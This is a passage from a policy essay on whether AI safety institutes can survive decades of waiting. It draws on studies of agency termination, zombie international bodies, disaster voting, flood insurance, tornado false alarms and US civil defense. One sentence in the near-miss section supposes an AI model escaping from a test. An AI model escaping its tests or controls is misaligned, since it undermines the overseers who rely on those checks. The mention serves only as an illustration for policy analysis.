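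| Learning from silence, constant rate | Support declines slowly with each quiet year | Officials who raise their estimates of the danger because nothing has happened |
| Learning from silence, single arrival | Support grows as the expected date approaches | Officials who lower their estimates while still expecting arrival by the same final date |

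## How long agencies and international bodies last

Scholars long assumed that government agencies almost never close. Downs made this part of his theory of ageing bureaus, and the political scientist Herbert Kaufman tested it in a 1976 book, *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* Kaufman used lists of US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and 1973. Of the 421 agencies he studied, only 27 had closed.

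Comparing lists of agencies from two dates, as Kaufman did for 1923 and 1973, misses any agency that was founded and closed between them. If a government founded 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1970, the first list would include none of them and the second would show only the 40 survivors. Lewis (2002) makes this criticism in *The Politics of Agency Termination* and adds that Kaufman looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to close than independent ones. The most informative figure from Kaufman's data is that about 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923 closed over the next fifty years, though many of them had already survived the years when agencies are most likely to close.

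Lewis tried to count every agency the US government founded between 1946 and 1997, using an official manual that lists closed agencies in an appendix. He counted an agency as closed if the government eliminated it and all its functions, or if its name, place and functions all changed together, but not if it only moved intact to another department. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies (59%) had closed, although the paper reports 62%.

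### What shortens or lengthens an agency's life

Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying lifetimes, to find out what made closure more likely. In this model, each condition multiplies an agency's yearly risk of closure by a fixed factor, and the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about how the risk changes with age.

An agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it began. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since no branch was then likely to protect the agency, and it more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government. It was highest for agencies that started under one party's full control and later faced the other party's full control. Lewis added the separate effects and reported a 236% increase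 in risk for these agencies, but effects in this kind of model multiply, and multiplying his published coefficients gives nearly five times the risk.

Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive decision. Lewis also checked whether an agency had its own budget line, as a rough sign of its size. Agencies that did were about 13% less likely to close, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could easily be zero. An AI body therefore gains more from a founding law than from its own budget line. The quick end of Biden's reporting rule, which rested only on an executive order, fits this pattern.

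Congress can also shield an agency from the president in more specific ways, such as giving its heads fixed terms or letting it bypass the White House's review of its budget. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, compared agencies with and without such protections, using nearly the same data. He estimated that agencies outside the normal budget review had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, against 20% for others. The difference for fixed terms was smaller, at 35% against 25%. Agencies whose top posts had to be divided between the parties were more than twice as likely as others to survive fifty years. Commissions did worse than agencies with a single head unless they also had these protections. About 48% of regulators survived fifty years, against 25% of other agencies.

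The fifty-year figures deserve some caution. They come mostly from extending a fitted curve, because only agencies created in 1946 and 1947 could have turned fifty by the end of the data. The data also include only 39 agencies that escaped the normal budget review. Lewis thinks protected agencies last because their policies stay close to what the middle member of Congress wants, but he had no measure of those policies, so he had to assume they stayed close. He also had no direct measure of an agency's supporters. Strong supporters might win protections for an agency at the start and also defend it later, so the survival he attributes to the protections may be due to the supporters.

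Even so, the results suggest that some AI institutions are likely to last longer than others. A licensing commission with a statute, fixed terms and seats for both parties has most of the features associated with a long life, while a safety institute that a minister or president set up alone has almost none. But under Stigler's theory, the licensing commission is also the body established companies would want most, so the design that lasts longest may be the most exposed to capture.

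### The odds of lasting twenty years

Lewis's data allow a rough estimate of how likely an agency is to survive until a late arrival of transformative AI. The 426 agencies lived through 6,550 agency-years in total (one agency existing for one year is one agency-year), and 251 of them closed. The average yearly rate of closure is therefore

r = 251 / 6,550 = 0.038, or 3.8%

If every agency faced this rate in every year of its life, the chance of lasting T years would be

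S(T) = e^(−rT)

This gives an agency about a 46% chance of lasting twenty years and a 32% chance of lasting thirty. An ordinary US agency created in 2023 would have slightly worse than even odds of still existing in 2043.

A founding statute would improve those odds. Agencies with one account for about half of all agency-years in Carpenter and Lewis's version of the data. If their annual risk of ending is half that of other agencies, an average risk of 3.8% implies roughly 2.5% with a statute and 5.1% without one. The chance of lasting twenty years would then be about 60% with a statute and 36% without.

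These numbers wrongly assume that an agency's risk of closure stays constant as it ages. Carpenter and Lewis tested several possible shapes for the risk and could firmly reject a constant one. Their sample excluded temporary agencies and a few others, leaving 398 agencies, of which 227 had closed. In the raw data, the risk was highest about five years after an agency began. The exact age is uncertain, because their fitted models put the peak anywhere from five to twelve years and their conclusion gives twelve. The decline after the early peak is clearer than the rise before it. A separate test found only weak evidence that the risk was higher in the fifth year than in the first, and could not distinguish the risk in the second year from that in the fifth.

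They also measured the effects of deficits and divided government that their model predicted. An agency's chance of surviving fifty years was more than 15 percentage points higher if it always faced large deficits than if it always faced surpluses. In one of their statistical models, though, the deficit effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the number of new agencies founded each year. An agency's risk of termination was over 60% higher when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. A safety institute might therefore be in more danger from a confident government with money to reorganize than from one short of cash.

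The New Deal best illustrates how badly assuming a constant closure rate can mislead. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed the 63 federal bodies that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. By 2007 only 16 were left. The 63 bodies existed for a combined 1,854 years, so the average closure rate was 2.5% a year. At a constant 2.5%, about 26% would have closed within twelve years, but 54% did. Almost a third still reached the age of fifty. These figures imply a closure rate of about 6.5% a year for the first twelve years and only about 1% a year from then until the fiftieth.

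| Age of the New Deal bodies | Still open, if the rate had been constant | Actually still open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 74% | 46% |
| 50 years | 28% | 32% |

The rate can fall even if no single agency becomes safer as it ages. Suppose that half of all new agencies are fragile, with a risk of 8% a year, and half are robust, with a risk of 1%. After twenty years, about 20% of the fragile ones and 82% of the robust ones remain. The average risk among the survivors has fallen from 4.5% to 2.4%, although no agency's own risk has changed. Downs would explain the same decline by the allies and habits that an agency acquires over time, and we can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right. The director of a fragile institute therefore can't count on it being safe after surviving ten years.

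AI institutions founded in 2023 probably face their highest risk of closure well before transformative AI arrives, if it arrives late. The institutes will be five years old in 2028 and twelve in 2035. One that is still open in 2035 would be much more likely to reach 2043 than one that had just started. If the older institute faced the same closure rate as New Deal agencies in their later years, it would have about a 92% chance of surviving those eight years.

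The New Deal record may overstate the risk that an institution closes in its early years, though. Several New Deal bodies existed to relieve poverty and unemployment during the Depression, and they closed when those problems eased. An institution that waits for a catastrophe has no similar point when its work is clearly finished. The closures also don't fit the idea that hostile successors close agencies, because 83% of them happened while Roosevelt's own party held the presidency and Congress.

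Boin and colleagues found that the effects of design changed as the bodies aged. Having a board or commission at the top increased the risk of termination for about six and a half years and reduced it afterward. Independence from existing departments had much the same effect. Being inside the executive branch appeared to lower the risk for about fourteen years and then raise it. A founding statute made no significant difference, contrary to Lewis's finding. Neither did a sunset clause, which ends a body on a set date unless someone renews it, although only 11 of the 63 bodies had one. With such a small sample, only large effects can be detected, and the ages at which the effects reverse are probably less precise than they look.

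### Britain, and the trouble with counting closures

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) found that the distance on the left-right scale between the government that founded a British public body and the one in office had practically no effect on the body's risk of closure. They studied 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and used budget speeches to place each government on the scale. A change of government might have been expected to do even more damage than in the United States, because a government with a majority in a parliamentary system can abolish most bodies without bargaining with a separate president.

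This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because Britain changed its governing party only once in those years, in 1997. The politics of the government in office did matter, with right-leaning governments closing more bodies when public debt was low or moderate and left-leaning ones closing more when it was high. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that parties may avoid closing bodies the other created for fear of retaliation, or that the bodies may adapt enough to each new government that it sees no need to close them. If the second explanation is right, a safety institute might survive by becoming less willing to report unwelcome findings.

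A body's purpose mattered more than party politics. Regulators had about half the yearly risk of bodies that existed to give consumers or other groups a voice, perhaps because abolishing a regulator makes investors doubt the government's promises. Bodies with executive powers had a little over half the risk of those that only advised. The British sample is useful here because almost half of its agency-years come from advisory bodies. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies and research institutions, so a safety institute that tests models and gives advice might not have qualified for his data. Britain's institute would not have qualified for the British sample either, because it is part of a ministry. If safety institutes last about as long as other advisory bodies, Lewis's 46% is probably too optimistic for them.

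Greasley and Hanretty recorded 420 closures in 5,713 agency-years, or 7.4% a year, almost twice Lewis's rate. Part of the difference comes from what they counted. They wanted to know when a body's reputation had to start again, so they included mergers, splits and departures from the public sector. In 2003, for example, the British government replaced the Independent Television Commission with Ofcom, which also took over the work of four other regulators. This counts as a closure under their rule, but a researcher who tracked the work instead of the organization would not have recorded one, because the government still regulated television.

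| Study | Bodies | Closures | Average yearly rate | Chance of lasting 20 years at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | US departmental agencies alive in 1923 | about 15% in fifty years | 0.3% | 94% |
| Lewis | US agencies from 1946 to 1997 | 251 of 426 | 3.8% | 46% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | Mostly the same agencies, without temporary ones | 227 of 398 | 3.6% | 49% |
| Boin and colleagues | US bodies from 1933 to 1936 | 47 of 63 | 2.5% | 60% |
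| Greasley and Hanretty | British arm's-length bodies, 1985 to 2008 | 420 of 723 | 7.4% | 23% |

An agency's chance of lasting twenty years is thus 23% in one respectable study and 94% in another. The rates also depend on how long the researchers tracked the agencies. Boin and colleagues counted mergers as closures too, but their average closure rate is low because a few old survivors added decades without a closure. The right-hand column is therefore more a comparison of samples and counting rules than a set of forecasts.

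Even a consistent rule for counting closures groups very different events. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. Congress also ended the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and work moved to the Geological Survey. Lewis describes both as terminations. The United States replaced four narcotics agencies with the Drug Enforcement Administration because it wanted more of the work they did. Each of the four counts as one closure in the data, as does the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely stops performing a function once it has started.

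The opposite error is to assume that an agency that survives can still do its job. Carpenter and Lewis did not record an agency as closed when politicians had only cut its budget until it could do little. Britain's Food Standards Agency, for example, was founded in 2000 after a decade of food scares. According to press reports, a new government considered abolishing it in 2010. Ministers kept it but took away its responsibility for checking that food matched its label. Investigators later found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef, and Britain's National Audit Office linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. A study of closures would record the agency as surviving throughout, and would do the same for a safety institute that kept its name but lost access to unreleased models.

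### International bodies that meet but make no progress

International organizations also die more often than scholars used to assume. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni collected data on every intergovernmental organization since 1815 and found that more than a third had died. Organizations with many and varied members survived better, and governments often preferred creating a new organization to reforming an old one. For AI, this suggests that an agreement among a few like-minded countries would be more fragile than a broad one, though a broad one would be harder to reach. It also suggests that when an international AI body goes out of date, governments may start another alongside it, as Hacker's account of layering would predict.

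Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international organizations for economic cooperation between 1948 and 2013. For each year, she classified an organization as dead if it was inactive, alive if it was active and its members traded with one another at least as much as predicted, and a zombie if it still met but its members traded less than predicted. The predictions came from a gravity model, which estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common language or border.

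Across all the years, about 52% were alive, 10% were dead and 38% were zombies. Counting only closures would give a survival rate of about 90%, because it would include the zombies.

Trade is an imprecise measure of an organization's performance, since a war or bad roads can depress trade whatever the organization does, and members may trade a lot without its help. It also misses useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States began in 1975 as a trade organization and achieved little on trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray tried to allow for such changes of mission in her checks, and her main results held. Even so, the 38% is better read as the share of organizations that were not visibly achieving their original purpose than as the share that were useless.

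Gray argues that organizations became zombies because they couldn't attract good staff or lacked the freedom to act. She couldn't measure staff quality directly, so she used the extra pay that the US State Department gives its employees for living in an organization's headquarters city. Organizations in cities where this pay was higher were more likely to be zombies, and those whose officials had real authority were more likely to be alive. The Caribbean Community has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when the organization began but later became poor and violent, a change the Caribbean governments couldn't have foreseen. A review commissioned by the organization found that young professionals tended to stay only long enough to improve their résumés, while many of the committed senior staff were past retirement age. The founders of a safety institute can't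 foresee the job market of 2040 either, and the institute could decline in the same way, even in a pleasant city, if AI companies kept hiring its best people.

Calling a preparedness body a "zombie" can be unfair. Gray acknowledges that governments may create an organization to lie dormant until they need it, and says this is more common in security than in trade. Her example is the Caribbean's Regional Security System, founded in 1982, which has done little since the invasion of Grenada in 1983 apart from sending troops to occasional exercises. Nobody can judge such a body by its output in quiet years, because catastrophes have no benchmark like the predicted trade figures used to judge trade bodies.

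Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, offers governments a more flexible way to judge an organization, which is to compare its meetings and activities with its own past record and classify it as alive, stagnant, changed, or in decline or dead. A stagnant organization has not necessarily failed, because if it keeps meeting, it can preserve its legal authority and institutional knowledge until governments want to use it again. The category of change covers bodies that have found new work, such as the postwar organization for European economic cooperation that became the OECD. Gray advises governments to find out whether an organization lacks political support or capable staff before they try to reform it, since more money will not help if its members no longer want anything from it.

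This measure would be better than counting closures, but it would still only measure activity. A safety institute that had stopped adapting but ran as many tests in 2040 as in 2026 would appear stable from its own record.

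## Experiments and natural experiments on support for preparedness

An institution that waits for a catastrophe needs voters, officials and its own staff to keep taking the danger seriously. Research on floods, hurricanes and tornadoes, most of it from the United States, offers some evidence of whether they would for twenty years. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and natural experiments. In the latter, chance decides who faces the danger, as when a storm hits one county and misses the next.

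### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They controlled for each county's usual voting habits and for national swings, so they were comparing changes in spending with changes in votes.

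Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This estimate was fairly precise, and its margin of error implies that the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the party at most about 0.12 points.

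Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Disasters caused an average of $47 billion in damage per election cycle, defined as the three years before a presidential election. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness, or $6.7 million, reduced that damage by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in one cycle, and about $15 when they included later cycles and adjusted for interest and depreciation. The uncertainty is large. Based on their standard error, the first figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. These are also averages, and the next project might be worth less than the ones the government had already chosen. But even the low end exceeds a dollar, yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

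Voters didn't reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, so the chance that a later president would get the credit doesn't seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness. Larger projects did no better. Relief spending won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. This is worse news for a safety institute than the main result, because nearly everything such an institute produces is a shared benefit. Even its work after an AI disaster, such as finding out which model was responsible, would not pay anyone directly.

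Healy and Malhotra call such voters myopic. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, argue that political scientists have been too quick to infer irrationality from how people vote after disasters. In their example, voters think the incumbent is probably more competent than a challenger, but can't see how well the incumbent has prepared for hurricanes. They re-elect the incumbent unless a hurricane strikes and reveals that the preparations were bad. Some incumbents therefore lose office after a hurricane even though voters don't blame them for the hurricane itself.

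Their model describes how well things go under a politician as

result = (q − s)^k + luck

where q is the politician's quality, s is the severity of the disaster, and k determines how the two interact. Suppose that q is 1.5 for a good politician and 1 for a poor one. If k = 1, the good politician's result is better by 0.5 whatever the severity, so rational voters simply allow for the storm and vote as they would have anyway. If k = ½, the gap grows from 0.22 without a disaster to 0.71 when s = 1. A disaster then makes quality easier to see, and rational voters respond to it.

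The model leaves out relief, so it bears only indirectly on Healy and Malhotra's findings. A related model by Gailmard and Patty, which Ashworth and colleagues cite, is more relevant because its rational voters may reward a politician who neglects prevention and then provides relief. If disasters reveal preparations, voters should reward earlier preparedness most where the damage was heavy. Healy and Malhotra included the interaction between earlier preparedness spending and damage in their regressions and found an effect close to zero. This test is weak because another party may have taken office since the spending and because preparedness itself reduces damage.

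A minister gains few votes by funding a safety institute in a quiet year, whether because voters can't see preparedness or because they mainly want payments. Publishing the institute's test results and holding public exercises might help in the first case, but would do little in the second.

### How long a flood stays in mind

Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used purchases of flood insurance to measure how long a disaster affects people's behavior. Americans decide every year whether to buy this insurance, and a flood hardly changes the price because the federal government sets rates nationally. A change in purchases is therefore a reasonable sign that people have changed their minds about the danger. The data cover eighteen years, about 27 million annual policies and 643 floods that the president declared disasters.

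After a flood, the share of homeowners with insurance in the affected communities rose by as much as 9% and then steadily declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer detect an effect. People in communities that hadn't flooded but shared a television market with one that had also bought more insurance. This increase was about a third as large and lasted six years. They responded just as strongly when the flooded community's history was unlike their own, which suggests that they were reacting more to the news than to what it implied about their own risk.

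Most of these communities had decades of flood records, and anyone could see detailed maps. A homeowner who used all this information would have learned little from one more flood and would not have forgotten it within nine years. Gallagher found that the pattern fits people who forget old floods, or who count only the floods since they moved in. Purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

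Turnover could affect a safety institute in the same way. A minister who took office in 2036 and most of the institute's staff might know about a 2027 AI accident only from reading about it. Good archives might not help, since the flood maps didn't. Insurance is an imperfect comparison, because a homeowner saves real money by dropping a policy, while a voter saves almost nothing by ceasing to care about a small agency. Still, if transformative AI came late, the institute would have to wait more than twice as long as the flood effect lasted.

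### Two meanings of "crying wolf"

In the fable, the villagers stop believing the boy, but they presumably still believe in wolves. People who invoke it about AI often mean something else as well, that after enough quiet years the public will doubt the danger itself. These are different losses, and Bayes' rule shows where each one enters:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

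Suppose a minister thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious AI danger this year, and that the institute is ten times as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it isn't. A warning raises the minister's estimate to about 17%. If false alarms have reduced that ratio to three, a warning raises the estimate only to about 6%. If the minister trusts the institute as much as ever, but quiet years have halved the starting estimate to 1%, a warning raises it to about 9%.

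A government could repair the first loss by appointing a new director or founding another institute, but neither step would help with the second. Ord's concern is that people will stop trusting forecasters whose dates pass without the predicted event. An official who assumes the risk is the same every year, and lowers the estimate after each quiet year, has changed their view of the danger itself.

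### False alarms

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher. These effects are large, about as important as how far in advance the warning came. But casualty counts can't show whether people ignored the warnings, or why.

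In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed members of 804 households by telephone within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings. Their coefficients imply that in counties where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

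The respondents' own beliefs weaken this apparently strong support for the fable. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though in most of these places more than half of warnings were false. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. If false alarms work by destroying trust, one would expect these people to act less, so the official figures may be a proxy for some other difference between counties. The results also call for caution because only 11% of the households sampled took part. *Cry Wolf Effect*, an analysis of four surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern United States, also disputes the idea that false alarms make the public complacent.

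Trainor and colleagues also asked respondents to define a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause, which a few attributed to lying. An AI institute whose forecast fails would probably encounter both views, and its reputation would depend partly on whether it had explained its reasons beforehand.

Laboratory experiments can separate trust from behavior more cleanly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. The analysis covered 354 students, who each made sixty decisions with imaginary money. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so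 it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most participants had advice from a computer program, which recommended salting when the chance of freezing was above a threshold that differed between groups.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance (1 = no influence) |
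|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but only by 0.43 points, less than half a standard deviation, and compliance did not rise with it. Participants gave their highest trust ratings to the program that missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, yet its advice had no net influence on what they did. An AI institute that warned only when it was nearly certain might likewise improve its reputation while becoming less useful, and even one event it missed could be catastrophic.

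Giving the probability of freezing along with the advice worked better than raising the threshold. At the 20% threshold, giving the probability increased compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost per night from about $1,050 to $991. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% without giving probabilities made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

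False alarms had a much smaller effect in the laboratory than the field studies suggest. One reason may be that the experiment never tested a reliable program, since even the most cautious one was wrong more than half the time it advised salting. Another may be that the students had only a few real dollars at stake.

### Near misses

People can come to see a danger as smaller without losing trust in those who warn about it, which is the second meaning of crying wolf. Near misses are an almost pure example. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that managers tend to count a near miss, where only chance prevented a failure, as a success, and then feel safer. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) applied the idea to households in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, and found that information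 about earlier near misses could lower people's estimates of the risk.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. If an AI model escaped from a test and did little damage, one official could conclude that the safeguards had worked and another that everyone had been lucky. A safety institute could influence that judgment by investigating the incident quickly and explaining how much of the good outcome was due to chance.

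Expertise may not protect officials from this mistake. According to Newswise, the research behind the 2011 paper found that professional risk experts lowered their guard just as the general public did.

### From floods to AI, and from voters to budgets

Floods and tornadoes recur, so a homeowner who has dropped an insurance policy may get a reminder within a few years, and the students in the salting game could judge their adviser by sixty outcomes. Transformative AI would arrive only once, so nobody could score an institute's warnings about it in the same way, and trust would probably depend more on the institute's general reputation and its record with smaller AI dangers. A missed date would also be weaker evidence of a bad forecast. A tornado warning that expires without a tornado was wrong, whereas a forecast of transformative AI by 2035 could be wrong about the date and still right about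 what arrives in 2045. It is doubtful that voters would make that distinction, given how little the flood records influenced homeowners.

Officials can also set budgets that depart from what voters reward. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending rose with disaster damage and went disproportionately to counties that had supported the president's party. Preparedness spending did neither to any significant degree, so something other than recent damage or votes was driving it. One influence was fear of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Excluding grants to fire departments, preparedness spending fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Including those grants, most of which were related to terrorism, it rose from $1.75 to $3.55. Floods and earthquakes were still as dangerous as before, but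 terrorism seemed more urgent to officials. An AI safety institute could lose its funding in the same way after a war or a pandemic, even if every minister still believed its warnings.

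## Civil defense in the United States since 1950

American civil defense is one of the longest examples of a public institution preparing for a catastrophe that did not come. President Harry Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950 to help the population survive a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb sixteen months earlier, and Chinese armies were driving American troops back in Korea. Later presidents moved the work through three more offices until Jimmy Carter merged it with disaster relief in 1979 to form the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). FEMA's most visible work today is helping people after hurricanes.

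### What presidents asked for and what Congress gave

The new agency first asked for $403 million, including $250 million to start a national system of shelters, and Congress granted less than $32 million. According to Blanchard (1986), in *American Civil Defense 1945-1984*, part of the reason was that by March 1951, when Congress considered the request, the front in Korea had begun to stabilize and the fear of a wider war had faded. The appropriations committees also thought that shelters were mainly a matter for states and cities. And the agency made a poor case. Its director had guessed that full protection would cost $300 billion, and nobody could say how many lives the first $250 million would save. The agency still asked for the same sum again in each of the next two years. Over those three years, Congress granted about a tenth of what Truman requested.

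*Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe 1981), an official history, covers thirty years of funding requests and grants. The table gives some of its figures, along with Blanchard's for 1984. A 1977 dollar bought about as much as five dollars do today.

| Fiscal year | Circumstances | Requested ($ million) | Granted ($ million) | Granted, in 1977 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Korean War | 403 | 32 | 99 |
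| 1953 | Truman's last request | 600 | 43 | 129 |
| 1957 | Alarm about fallout | 123 | 94 | 243 |
| 1962 | Berlin crisis | 208 | 208 | 580 |
| 1963 | After Berlin | 757 | 128 | 285 |
| 1965 | After the shelter bill stalled | 358 | 105 | 219 |
| 1969 | Vietnam War | 77 | 61 | 111 |
| 1980 | FEMA's first full year | 109 | 100 | 80 |
| 1984 | Reagan's military buildup | 253 | 169 | about 103 |

(The constant-dollar figure for 1962 also counts about $50 million from an earlier appropriation, and the 1963 row includes a supplementary request.)

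The largest jump came in the summer of 1961, when the Soviet Union threatened Western access to Berlin. President Kennedy called civil defense "insurance" against an irrational attack or a miscalculation and asked for $207.6 million. For the first time, Congress approved the whole amount. By early 1962, public interest had fallen almost to its level before the crisis. Congress granted only $113 million of the $695 million Kennedy requested next.

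The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived interest in civil defense. A House subcommittee that had been skeptical of subsidizing fallout shelters in schools, hospitals and similar buildings came to support the idea after long hearings, and the House passed the shelter bill in September 1963. A month later, a different House subcommittee, which controlled the funding, cut the year's civil defense request from $347 million to $88 million, although the final amount was somewhat higher. In March 1964, the senator in charge of the shelter bill set it aside because President Johnson would not endorse it.

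Each crisis therefore raised support for about a year at most. Homeowners in Gallagher's study kept buying extra flood insurance for much longer, but a flood had damaged their communities. The Berlin and Cuban crises were near misses that destroyed no American homes, and people could easily conclude afterward that deterrence had worked.

The government used the money from the one year of good funding under Kennedy to survey existing buildings for space that would protect people from fallout. By November 1963 it had found room for 110 million people and stocked space for 14 million. The survey could start at once because it needed no new law or construction, while the shelter subsidies needed a separate act of Congress, which they did not get while interest was high. An AI institute that expects a brief surge of interest after an accident should have projects ready that it can begin under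 its existing powers.

As Blanchard points out, the comparison with insurance gave Congress no way to judge how large the premium should be, so officials could use it to justify Kennedy's large program and the much smaller ones of the 1970s equally well.

### Plans that the weapons overtook

Civil defense planners could not keep up with the weapons. The first plans relied on shelters in the cities. Once hydrogen bombs could destroy a whole city, the federal civil defense agency's second director decided to evacuate people. Then, in March 1954, an American test in the Pacific showed that fallout could kill across thousands of square miles, so evacuees on the road would be in danger. The agency still kept its evacuation policy through 1955. Under one plan, people would have dug trenches beside the highways and covered them with tar paper. When the agency finally proposed a $32 billion shelter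 system, President Eisenhower refused to pay for it, although Finland and Sweden were building shelters for much of their populations. Soviet missiles soon cut the likely warning time from hours to minutes.

Yoshpe concluded that thirty years of effort had produced only a marginal program. Bardyl Tirana, who ran it in the late 1970s, estimated that a large attack would kill about 140 million Americans and that all the work since 1950 might add six to eight million survivors.

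Even a marginal program might have been worth its price. Congress granted about $4.7 billion over the thirty years, in 1977 dollars. With seven million extra survivors, that comes to about $670 for each of them if the attack happened. If the chance of an attack was only 1%, the cost per expected life saved was

$670 / 0.01 = $67,000

This figure is rough. Tirana was estimating the effect of his own program as it stood in 1979, and some scientists doubted that a country could survive such an attack in any meaningful sense. He also thought most of the gain came from telling the public how to protect itself against fallout, which was probably among the cheapest parts of the program. Still, the calculation shows that an institution can look like a failure to its own historian and yet have been worth the money.

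### How floods replaced bombs

The change of mission began in the states. By 1955, thirty-nine of them allowed civil defense programs to deal with other hazards, including natural disasters (Patrick Roberts, *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, 2014). Local offices could use their trained volunteers, communications equipment and evacuation plans in fires and floods, which gave taxpayers a reason to pay for these resources.

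People soon began to judge civil defense by how it handled storms. Portland, Oregon, closed its office in 1963 after it performed poorly in a windstorm, and the fire and police agencies took over its command center and evacuation planning. In 1965, Hurricane Betsy killed at least 75 people, most of them in Louisiana. The physicist Edward Teller argued that New Orleans could hardly be ready for a nuclear attack if it had not been ready for Betsy. City officials also treated hurricanes as part of civil defense's job, and they defended their office by pointing to its warnings and to the tens of thousands of people in its shelters.

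As the budget for nuclear preparations shrank, John Davis, who ran the Pentagon's civil defense office under President Nixon, sought a bigger role for it in peacetime disasters. In 1972 the administration made "dual use" official policy, so the same plans and equipment were supposed to serve for both attacks and natural disasters. A new Defense Civil Preparedness Agency replaced Davis's office and stopped marking and stocking fallout shelters, planning to resume in a crisis. Three weeks later, Nixon signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defenses. Blanchard suspects that the administration no longer wanted strong civil defense either, because the treaty assumed that each side would leave its population exposed to the other's missiles.

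Dual use protected the original mission only in principle. Many local directors lost interest in anything but natural disasters, and the federal office was lax about checking that its money still bought anything useful in a nuclear attack. In late 1975, the White House budget office tried to reverse the policy. It argued that peacetime disasters were the states' responsibility and limited federal help for the 1977 fiscal year to preparations for an attack. State and local governments responded by pressing for a single agency for all emergencies, which helped lead to FEMA.

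Nuclear planning then returned for a few years. The Reagan administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion program that relied heavily on moving people out of cities during a crisis. Opponents said it was part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war, and the House appropriations committee did not believe the evacuations would work. Congress granted $148 million of the $252 million requested for the first year. It had also changed the law in December 1981 to allow civil defense money to be spent on peacetime disasters, but only where this "contributes to, and does not detract from" preparation for an attack.

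Louis Giuffrida, Reagan's first FEMA director, wanted the agency to have a large role in national security. Its staff drafted a secret plan that included martial law, and the attorney general objected to making FEMA an "emergency czar". Giuffrida resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation of alleged fraud and mismanagement. The episode discouraged later directors from seeking such a role for the agency.

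### Hurricane Andrew and James Lee Witt

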